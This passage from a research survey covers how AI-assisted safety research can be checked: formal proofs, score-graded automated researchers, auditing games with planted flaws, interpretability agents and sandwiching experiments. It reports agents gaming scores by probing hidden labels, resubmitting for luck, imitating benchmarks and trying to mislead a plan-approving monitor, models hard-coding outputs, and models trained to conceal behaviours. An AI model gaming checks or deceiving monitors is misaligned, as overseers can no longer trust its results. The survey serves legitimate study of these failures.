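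Some of these limits are already easing. RISC-V is easier to model than x86, which is far more widely used. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof covering a complete Linux program on x86. Experts produced the proof with help from frontier models. It covers the compiled program rather than the source code, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being free of bugs.

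### Whether the statement says what was meant

A proof checker can verify a proof without establishing that the proven statement is the one the researcher needed. Suppose a researcher asks for a sorting program and a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies that statement. The researcher also needed to require that the output contain the same items as the input. In safety research, an assistant might prove that a monitor flags every transcript containing a command from a list of dangerous ones. The proof would be valid even if the list left out the most dangerous command.

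Tolmach and Klaus (2026) say in *The proof is in the spec* that this is now the hard part of the work. They discuss how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise some of the company's software and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real, but point out that finding bugs this way doesn't show that the code is correct. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification but warns that people mean many things by "formally verified", and that verified systems can still have bugs.

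The danger is greatest when the same assistant writes both the statement and the proof. It may choose a weak statement because that is easier to prove, and the checker will accept the proof. One remedy is to start from a statement that somebody else wrote for another purpose. The fuzz tests in the library project already existed, and Claude separately proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows a published standard. Another remedy is to write the statement once for a whole class of tasks. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a generator that automatically produces the correctness condition for each translation from Rocq into Lean. People examine the generator once, however many translations the assistant makes, but an error in the generator would affect all of them.

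Only part of the AI-written mathematics that OpenAI released in October 2026 had a formal check. The release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, written by an unreleased model that had been given about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate, a proof that a computer can check. It also reported that, four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

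OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction the other two depended on. Another 14 proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics. They are probably right, and the faults are few for such a large release. But a proof checker would catch a sign error, and these 17 are only the faults that people found in the first few days. For results without formal proofs, readers have to use how hard mathematicians have looked for errors to estimate how many remain.

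### Research graded by a score

Very little safety research produces a theorem, but much more produces a number, such as how often a trained model gives the right answer, that a computer can calculate on data the assistant has never seen. Researchers call such work outcome-gradable. The check is weaker than a proof, because a good score on some questions doesn't logically guarantee a good score on others.

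In April 2026, Anthropic tested how much of this work an assistant could do alone. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, chose the problem of training a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. This stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak teacher labels the training examples, sometimes wrongly, and the researcher looks for a way to train the strong "student" so that it does better than its teacher. Success is measured as performance gap recovered (PGR):

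PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best attainable score − teacher's score)

The best attainable score is the same student's score after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student could reach 80% with correct labels, and a new method gets it to 75%. The method has recovered 15 of the 20 percentage points between the teacher's score and the best attainable one, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.75. A method that leaves the student no better than its teacher has a PGR of 0.

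The models were small, with a teacher of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the authors first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each had its own workspace, a forum for sharing findings, a store for code and a vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools. The workspaces contained no correct labels, so the agents tested their ideas by sending predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR.

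After five days and 800 hours of combined work, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison with the two people was uneven because the agents worked several times as many hours and could invent methods rather than tune old ones. Still, $22 an hour is cheap for research that nearly closed the gap. The agents did worse when they all started from the same place, because they soon settled on similar ideas. They also did worse when the researchers prescribed a fixed workflow.

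Wen and colleagues then tested two of the methods on new tasks, judging answers to maths problems and judging computer programs. They allowed the settings to change but not the methods. Anthropic reported that the best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. It relied on the student's own untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

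Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the results had "vanished in production". That slightly overstates the finding, because the trial covered only one method and a very simple way of reading the model's preferences. The method had scored 0.78 on the original task, which wasn't the agents' best score, although Anthropic's summary describes the method as the most effective. The trial does show that a PGR near 1 on two small models is poor evidence of how well a method will work on a large one.

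### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. They picked the most common answer to maths questions, ran programs to see whether they worked, and learned to recognise which AI model had written a program and which models were usually right. They trained the same method from many random starting points and kept the luckiest result. They also inferred some of the hidden labels by changing an answer and seeing how their score changed.

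Wen and colleagues had worked hard to prevent this. For example, they balanced right and wrong programs at every level of difficulty so that an agent couldn't guess from difficulty alone. But they predicted none of the hacks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

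If an agent can query a hidden test set as often as it likes, the answers gradually leak, because every score contains a little information about them. An agent that keeps whatever raises its score will gradually fit its method to those particular questions, even if it doesn't intend to cheat. The figure of 0.97 is therefore probably somewhat too high, and the results on maths and code are better evidence of what the agents discovered.

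Testing on harder or slightly different questions didn't solve the problem either. On maths and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on test questions from outside the training distribution, because the same patterns occurred there. Wen and colleagues concluded that researchers should test such methods on datasets that played no part in the search.

### Ten alignment failures and a hidden benchmark

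In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied this advice in a larger experiment. They chose ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for a training method that would reduce it in a small open model. Every method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

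Chen and colleagues measured each failure with three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. This resembles PGR, except that the upper limit is a perfect score rather than the score the model could achieve with correct labels. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any of the numbers is zero. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third gets 53% from an ordinary average but 0% from a geometric mean, so an agent can't score well by improving only the easy benchmarks.

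The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the test questions. They also knew there would be another benchmark, which the researchers stored under a separate user account that the agents had no permission to read. Before training anything, an agent had to write a short paper explaining its method and why it should work. The system froze this text before there were any results, so the agent couldn't revise its explanation to fit them. One AI monitor read the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using benchmark data or copying answers from a stronger model, and another checked that the code matched the paper.

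The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further tests also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and they beat the untrained model in nearly all comparisons made using Petri, an automated tool that tests a model's conduct in simulated conversations.

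Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and each person could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, every human idea either failed to score above zero or failed the test for lost capabilities.

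Chen and colleagues decline to call this a direct comparison, although the agents clearly outscored the people. The people submitted a written proposal and never saw how it performed, while the agents could try something, look at the score and try again. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. A fairer reading is that trial and error beats a single educated guess, at least when a score is available within the hour. The result doesn't show whether the agents would beat the same people given the same number of attempts.

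After the runs, Chen and colleagues used AI monitors to search the agents' work and written reasoning for cheating. They confirmed it in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery". In ten it made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approved its plans. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39 attempts, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for its failure, and none won.

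Chen and colleagues don't report what share of cheating the monitors catch, so the true rate of cheating could be higher than the monitors found. Anthropic was "cautiously optimistic" that they had found most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its reasoning, but warned that future models might not.

### Which safeguards did the work

The best evidence concerns using several benchmarks at once. Chen and colleagues repeated the search for defences against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page take over a model, with only one benchmark to score it. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others from the original set, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). Similarly, in a larger trial on jailbreaks, three teams each worked from a different benchmark and improved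 the score on it, but produced almost no average change on the benchmarks they hadn't seen.

The prompt-injection trial also casts doubt on relying on a single hidden benchmark. The narrow method closed 69.4% of the gap on InjecAgent, which the main experiment had kept hidden for this failure. A researcher who looked only at InjecAgent would have concluded that the method worked in general, although it had failed on two other tests of the same weakness. One hidden test is much better than none, but it can miss the same problems as the tests available to the agent.

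Submitting a whole trained model, rather than a list of predictions, probably helped too. The evaluator ran the model on the questions, so an agent could no longer change one answer and see how the score changed. This blocked the trick that had exposed labels in April, whatever the agents intended.

The check for lost capabilities rejected a method only if the model had clearly become worse at general knowledge, maths or following instructions. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within its margin of error, so the methods passed, but a drop in all ten is hard to attribute to chance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". Anthropic's summary overstates the result by describing fixes found "without degrading capabilities".

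Chen and colleagues didn't run the experiment without the code monitors or the frozen papers, so we don't know how much either contributed. They removed other parts of the system one at a time while agents worked on sycophancy. Without the shared forum, the best score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. A literature review seemed to help, and internet access made no detectable difference. Each of these trials was run only once, and they measured how fast the agents improved but not how honestly they did it.

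### Is checking easier than doing?

Leike's 2022 proposal depended on people being able to evaluate research more easily than they can produce it. This is plainly true of formal proofs once somebody has written the statement to be proved. It was also true of the April experiment, where Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. They expect such checking to get harder. If training rewards agents only for results, agents may eventually produce methods that score well for reasons no person can follow, which they call "alien science".

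Somebody also has to build the check. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 questions and 25 model responses by hand before accepting each benchmark. That is modest work for a test that can judge hundreds of methods, but it gives only limited evidence that the test is sound, since 25 correct labels only support the claim that fewer than about 11% are wrong. An error in a benchmark matters more than an error in one piece of research, because the agents will keep whatever methods exploit it.

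Even a sound measure can stop tracking the goal when an agent optimizes for it hard enough. For example, a model that refuses every request is very resistant to jailbreaks but useless. In the jailbreak trial, some methods cut the share of harmless requests the model answered to 6%, and on two of the three benchmarks, methods that made the model refuse too much scored far higher than those that didn't. Chen and colleagues saw the same problem when they had agents work on ten kinds of harm together in two larger open models. On the smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, the best acceptable method scored 21.6, while one that made the model refuse too many harmless requests scored 48.0. The researchers had anticipated this and rejected such methods. They also added a test for gibberish, because it contains no harmful content for a judge to detect.

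The main experiment showed signs of a subtler gap between score and goal. Chen and colleagues took four methods for reducing deception, from the bottom of the ranking to the top, and tested each with Petri, which rates dishonesty from 1 to 10. The untrained model scored 7.5. The bottom method scored 8.1, so training had made the model more dishonest even though the benchmarks showed a slight improvement. A method from the middle scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7, so the searching that led from the middle method to the winner had produced no measurable gain in honesty. For prompt injection, the winner was only slightly better than the middle method. With four methods for each of two failures, this is only a hint, and the small models may have had little room left to improve. But it suggests that a researcher should stop trusting further gains on a benchmark once an independent test no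 longer improves with it.

Checking is also slow or impossible for some of the failures that matter most. An agent that gets a score within an hour can try hundreds of ideas. But if a failure appears only after a model has worked alone for several days, each attempt takes days to judge, and a very rare failure may take many such runs to appear once. A failure that nobody has thought of has no benchmark. Chen and colleagues worry that safety will improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get.

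Delegating only checkable work can make this imbalance worse, even though it gives researchers more time for vague and difficult questions, which was part of the reason for building these agents. If work on measurable problems costs a few dollars an hour and work on other problems still needs an experienced person at $150 an hour, the measurable problems will probably get most of the progress. The agents also tended to refine what the literature already contained. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same published technique. In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge considered surprising. The resulting method was much better in Petri's tests for power seeking and worse for sycophancy, so the usual approach may miss good ideas, but requiring novelty doesn't always produce better ones.

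Splitting work into checkable pieces also loses some judgement. A team can have a correct script, a valid proof and a genuine test score, and still combine them into a conclusion that doesn't follow. Chen and colleagues' work on deception concerned models that lie under pressure, and they deliberately limited the hidden benchmark to that problem. They regard a model that lies when told to as a different case that may need a different fix. Someone who read only that the agents had closed 82% of the deception gap could easily believe that the method dealt with both cases, even though every check in the experiment had passed.

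## Testing interpretability and auditing assistants on known answers

Some assistants explain what goes on inside a model or search it for hidden flaws. If an assistant reports that a model has no secret loyalties, researchers can't look up the answer or confirm it with a test script. But they can test the assistant on models whose flaws they already know, and count how often it finds a flaw that is there (a hit), overlooks one (a miss) or reports one that isn't there (a false alarm). If the known cases resemble the unknown ones, researchers can use these rates to judge how seriously to take the assistant's next report.

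### Planting errors and counting the catches

Suppose a team plants 50 errors in its evaluation scripts and asks an assistant to find the faults. The assistant finds ten, so its estimated catch rate is 0.2, with a 95% interval from about 0.11 to 0.33. After 300 clean reviews, the upper bound on the error rate would be 5% if the catch rate were exactly 0.2, but across that interval it could be anywhere from 3% to 9%. If the team planted 200 errors and the assistant found 40, the interval for the catch rate would narrow to between 0.15 and 0.26.

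The test can also show roughly how many real errors remain. Suppose the assistant finds ten planted errors and four genuine ones. If it catches both kinds at the same rate, here one in five, the scripts had about 20 genuine errors and about 16 are still there.

A catch rate means little without a false-alarm rate, since an assistant that flags every script catches every error. The team therefore also needs scripts it knows are sound. Suppose the assistant flags 2% of those. In a batch of 1,000 new scripts, ten of them faulty, it would flag about two faulty scripts and 20 sound ones, so only one flag in eleven would be correct. Someone would have to check all 22, and the assistant would still miss eight faulty scripts.

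### Auditing games

When the assistant's job is to audit models, a model organism, meaning a model deliberately given a flaw, replaces the planted error. Researchers confirm that the model has the flaw, then ask an auditor who hasn't been told about it to find it. Anthropic published an auditing game in March 2025, with people as the auditors. It had trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. The model then did whatever it believed reward models would score highly, including things its training had never rewarded. Three of the four teams found this hidden objective. Such games are hard to repeat because a team that has heard the answer can't play the same game again.

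An AI agent can play as often as researchers like. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same game to an agent that could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. It solved the game 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and it tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the figure to 42%. But just five independent attempts at 13% would include a correct one about half the time, so either the agents were making the same mistakes or the pooling sometimes discarded the right answer.

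The project also included an agent that builds tests for a particular behaviour. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*, the researchers ran it five times on each of ten models instructed to behave in some odd way. The agent had trouble with subtle quirks, such as self-promotion and deliberately weak research.

One hidden objective and ten instructed models are too few to estimate a catch rate well. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger set. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents that described it, then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a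 stronger method. This produced 56 models.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was the auditor and investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it listed ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if another model judged that any of them matched the planted behaviour.

| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
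| A helper model that gets the target to write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| A helper model that supplies the first words of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri | 30.9% |
| A tool that alters the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The tool for honesty did harm because the altered models often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, which sent the auditor after false leads.

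These rates measure only how often the auditor catches planted flaws. An auditor can succeed with nine wrong guesses out of ten, and because every model has a planted flaw, the auditor is never tested on recognising a model without one. Some guesses counted as wrong may also describe real quirks of Llama that nobody planted. A developer who used this auditor on a new model would get ten suspicions whether or not anything was wrong. To interpret them, the developer would also need to see what the auditor reports about models without planted flaws.

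### Good evidence that the auditor misses

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the auditor. They call this the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the auditor simply didn't use the tool. For example, in two thirds of the runs where it could have the target continue a piece of raw text, it never did. Giving the same technique to a helper model, which tried many texts automatically, produced the best result in the table.

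In other cases the auditor had the evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One group of models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the tests' expected answers into their code. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into more readable parts, picked out activity related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor followed up with general questions about puzzles and code. The same tool did help on models that were sceptical of AI regulation, where it raised the auditor's successes from one run in 16 to eight in 16.

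Testing the tool alone would therefore have overstated its usefulness. A developer who relies on the tool and the auditor together needs to measure their combined catch rate, and remeasure it whenever either one changes.

### Petri on known answers

Petri is Anthropic's open-source tool for automated audits, which Chen and colleagues used to rate the honesty of their trained models. Petri scores each simulated conversation for how concerning and how bizarre it is. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the first version of Petri on their models with 106 of its standard scenarios. They kept the 50 highest-scoring transcripts for each model and let the auditor read the transcripts or summaries of them.

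With Petri, the auditor did slightly worse overall than with chat alone, but it was better at finding some flaws. In 64 runs on models that defer to users who are wrong, it identified the flaw 41 times, compared with 17 with chat alone. In 64 runs on models that withhold information to protect animals, it did so only 37 times, compared with 60. Most of the standard scenarios give the model opportunities for serious sabotage, and Petri's designers never meant them to cover every flaw. Auditors that read the summaries also asked the model about a third as many questions as the others, and half of these auditors used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation.

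The 30.9% catch rate therefore depends on how well a small model reads the summaries, as well as on Petri itself. For models that grow steadily more excited as a conversation goes on, the summaries described the behaviour directly, but the auditor misread it as sycophancy. A better reader would probably raise the rate, but the narrow choice of scenarios would remain a problem for anyone who takes a good Petri score as a sign of general good conduct.

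Anthropic has since released Petri 2.0, in January 2026, which added 70 scenarios and made it harder for models to recognise the conversations as tests. In March, Anthropic proposed measuring how easily an observer can tell Petri's transcripts from real use. This measure is useful, but even a perfectly realistic conversation may not trigger a model's flaw. Another study from January found that Anthropic's pre-deployment audits could catch a model trained to sabotage the company openly, though this is about the easiest kind of saboteur to catch.

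### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

All of these rates are for flaws that researchers planted deliberately. Such flaws are probably easier to find in one respect, because brief training on a single behaviour leaves a compact trace. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* presents a method that subtracts the original model's weights from the altered model's and keeps only the main direction of the difference. This isolates the planted behaviour because the change from training is so concentrated. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) compares altered models with their originals one neuron at a time, which also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. A flaw that developed gradually over a model's whole training may be much more spread out, and there may be no clean earlier version of the model for comparison.

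In another respect, planted flaws may be harder to find than natural ones. The AuditBench models were trained not to confess, while a natural flaw in a model that isn't hiding anything might come out in ordinary conversation.

The direction of the bias is therefore hard to determine, but it could be large. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same 14 behaviours in every group of models, yet average success across the tools ranged from 51.3% to 22.2% depending on how they trained the models. The models that were easiest to audit had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. If the planting method matters this much, whether a flaw is planted or natural could easily matter as much, so a cautious developer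 would plan for the 22.2% success rate.

Real failures that developers discovered in some other way would make better test cases. Anthropic has investigated several incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems. After such an investigation, a developer has a model with a natural flaw and a fairly good account of it, and could ask a new assistant to find the flaw from scratch. Such cases will be rare, and once the account is public, an assistant may have read it.

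### Published findings as an answer key

That risk is serious for interpretability, where the obvious known answers are explanations that human researchers have published. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent to reproduce such explanations and then examined what its good results meant.

They used six published analyses of circuits, the groups of components inside a language model that perform a task. In the best-known one, the model reads that Mary and John went to a shop and that John gave a drink to someone, and it has to supply the name "Mary". Two of the analyses covered this task, in different models. The others covered choosing a larger number, completing acronyms, naming the colours of objects and keeping track of which object is in which box. The circuits had between 8 and 64 components, most of them attention heads,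 which carry information from one word of a text to another.

The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, received the list of components in a circuit and 20 examples of the task. It studied one component at a time. In each round, it reviewed its latest results, wrote down three to five hypotheses and chose new experiments. It could check which words an attention head attended to, convert the model's intermediate activations into a next-word prediction, or replace a component's output with its output on a different sentence and see what changed. It used about 14 of these operations per component on average, over four or five rounds. Claude then grouped components with similar functions, and GPT-5 judged whether each explanation matched the published one.

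The agent's explanations agreed fairly well with the human ones, though seldom completely. Haklay and colleagues also gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results and had it explain each component in one pass. This did about as well, so the agent's hypotheses and follow-up experiments made no consistent difference to its score. Either the extra research added little, or comparing final answers can't detect what it added. Haklay and colleagues lean toward the second explanation, because the agent sensibly tested whether its explanations held for new kinds of sentence, but this testing didn't count toward its score.

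The published answers were also less reliable than an answer key should be. Earlier researchers had described one head as a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token (a word or piece of a word) just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. Scoring against the published label would therefore have favored an agent that repeated it over one that described the head more accurately.

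Claude could also recall some of the answers. Asked what it remembered about the circuit for the Mary and John task, it listed individual attention heads and their functions without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, showed signs of remembering the circuit too. Claude's recall would have been easy to overlook, because during the analysis it never mentioned recognising the task, mostly used its own terms, and still made mistakes. For other tasks, Claude could guess a plausible mechanism without any evidence.

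To test how much Claude was relying on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones. An agent relying only on memory would be equally accurate however much noise was added. Accuracy fell sharply once noise made up more than 70% of the mixture, so Claude was using the evidence at least in part. Below that level accuracy hardly changed, which could mean that Claude fell back on memory or that the true pattern was still detectable despite the noise.

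Haklay and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't need a human answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping them should barely change what the model does. A head has one set of weights that decides where it attends (KQ) and another that decides what information it passes on (OV). They swapped each set separately and measured how far the model's predictions moved:

distance between two heads = ½ × (√JSD after swapping KQ + √JSD after swapping OV)

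JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. The silhouette score measures this on a scale from −1 to 1. Across the five tasks, random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, and the human experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's groupings scored, on average, between −0.13 and 0.07. On four of the five tasks, groupings with higher scores tended to agree more with the experts'.

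An agent that recites a paper passes this test only if the paper's grouping is right. But the test only covers the grouping, so an agent could group the right heads together and still describe their function wrongly. The experts also scored 0.02 on one task, which suggests that either their grouping or the measure is weak there.

### Questions with no published answer

Researchers can prevent a model from relying on remembered answers by testing it on work that isn't public yet. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the people who wrote the papers graded the results. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing credit and full internet access.

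The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with ideas much like the original authors', but tested them on small datasets they had made up or picked by hand, and presented the lack of an effect as a finding. That mistake would be dangerous in safety research, where "we found no sign of deception" can be grounds for releasing a model. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their money for model use unspent.

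AI reviewers had already pointed out many of the same faults, and the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of revision. The checking worked reasonably well here, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of fixing the faults.

Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate. The graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. They had also spent months on questions that the agents had six days to answer. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests using GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's own coding agent and saw nearly all the same failures, so they weren't specific to one model or one set of tools. Stronger models have come out since, and the test is easy to repeat if researchers will share their unpublished questions.

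Replication, in which an agent repeats a published experiment, comes closer to having an answer key. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) made 310 tasks by removing individual results figures from 100 papers. An agent had an hour and a share of one graphics processor to reproduce the missing figure, on a smaller scale if necessary. GPT-5.5 marked each attempt on the figure, whether the experiment really tested the paper's claim, and whether the agent had cheated. To check these marks, Falck and colleagues collected 117 rankings of attempts from 20 researchers who had doctorates or were working towards them.

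They also trained a small model, Faraday, to direct a larger coding agent on such tasks. On papers from fields outside its training, Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of tasks. Falck and colleagues say that Faraday built the mechanism a paper describes, while the larger models were more likely to hard-code outputs or take shortcuts that made the result look better. A matching figure is therefore weak evidence unless someone examines how the agent produced it. The papers were also well known and the agents could go online, so they could have learned a removed figure's contents elsewhere.

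Anyone who wants to use such an agent to check the literature also has to know how often it fails to replicate sound results. Suppose it reproduces 80% of sound results and 10% of unsound ones, and 90 papers out of 100 are sound. It will fail on 18 sound papers and nine unsound ones, so two thirds of its failures will be false alarms. Replica, Falck and colleagues' set of tasks, can't supply these rates because it uses the published figure as its reference. To measure them, researchers would need one group of results that several independent teams have confirmed and another that they know to be wrong.

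The cleanest test is to ask the assistant to forecast the result of an experiment that nobody has run, because it can't have memorised the result. An interpretability assistant might have to estimate the probability that disabling a certain attention head will change the model's answer. The tester can score each forecast by the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the answer changes and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower is better. If 30% of such experiments change the answer, an assistant with no information about individual heads can forecast 30% every time and average 0.21. An assistant has to score below 0.21 before its explanations deserve any credit. Forecasts test understanding only for the kinds of experiment that people can feasibly run, and they can't show that the assistant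 chose the right experiments.

### Reading internal activity in practice

The tools that Anthropic now uses most directly for safety turn a model's internal activity into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool made of two models. The first writes a description of some internal activity, and the second tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards both models for an accurate reconstruction, so the original activity serves as a known answer. But a match only shows that the text carries the right information to the second model. The training doesn't require the text to give a human reader a true impression.

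Auditing agents with this tool did better than those without it at finding the flaw in a deliberately misaligned model. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool also revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Nobody had planted these cases, so there was no known answer to check against, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used other methods to corroborate the findings.

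In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term goal of fully understanding how models work, towards research that could help with safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on tools that put internal activity into words, but Lindsey reports that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In a survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also consider it unclear whether current methods are good enough to handle the crucial failures that tests of behaviour miss.

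The need for such tools is growing faster than the evidence that they work. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Written reasoning is one of the few independent sources researchers can use to check a description of a model's internal activity.

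## Sandwiching: checking whether an assistant makes overseers more accurate

Tests with planted flaws measure how well an assistant finds problems by itself. Often, though, a person makes the final judgement and the assistant only helps, for example by collecting evidence or criticising an answer. A sandwiching experiment measures whether people judge more accurately with this help than without it, using questions that they can't answer reliably but experts can. It is called sandwiching because the model's ability on these questions falls between that of the people supervising it and that of the experts.

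### How the experiment works

The supervisors are non-experts who understand the task and want to get it right, but lack some of the necessary knowledge. The model has much of that knowledge but often gives wrong answers. The experts can tell which answers are right, and they participate only at the end.

Suppose the questions are about surgery. The researchers choose an oversight method, such as letting people question the model for ten minutes. The non-experts use it to answer the questions, without help from surgeons or textbooks, until they think their answers are reliable. Surgeons score the answers only afterward. If the results are poor, the researchers change the method and repeat the experiment.

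The experts' answers have to stay hidden from the non-experts because the experiment simulates a future in which nobody has the answers. If the non-experts could see the answers along the way, they would learn which of their tactics worked, and real overseers of a very capable model won't have that advantage. The aim is a method that people can use correctly the first time, without feedback.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, proposed the design in 2021. One of her examples was medical advice. GPT-3, an early large language model, had absorbed more medical research than any doctor, along with a lot of outdated research and uninformed social media posts. She asked whether people with no medical training could get it to give only sound advice, without consulting a doctor or the medical literature.

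### Why the result must beat the model alone

Suppose non-experts answer 50% of the questions correctly on their own and 70% with the model's help, while experts answer 90%. The help closes 20 of the 40 percentage points between non-experts and experts, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5.

A sandwiching experiment needs a second comparison, with someone who always accepts the model's answers. If the model gets 75% right by itself, people who score 70% with its help may have closed half the gap, but using their own judgement made their score worse than if they had accepted every answer.

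Two rates decide whether people beat this baseline. In 100 questions with two options each, the model gets 75 right and 25 wrong. If the overseers correct ten of its errors but reject 15 of its right answers, they end up with 70. Let a be the model's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the overseers correct (their catch rate), and f the share of its right answers that they wrongly reject. Then:

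overseers' accuracy = a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × c

This is greater than a only if f/c is less than (1 − a)/a. If the model is right 75% of the time, overseers must reject right answers at less than a third of the rate at which they reject wrong ones. If it is right 95% of the time, the limit is one nineteenth. Overseers whose judgement stays the same will therefore be less accurate than if they simply accepted the model's answers, once the model is good enough.

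Catch rate matters as well as overall accuracy. Someone who always defers catches no errors, while the overseers who scored 70% caught ten. Those overseers are well worth having if a missed error could mean releasing a dangerous model and a false alarm means a day of extra checking.

### The first experiment

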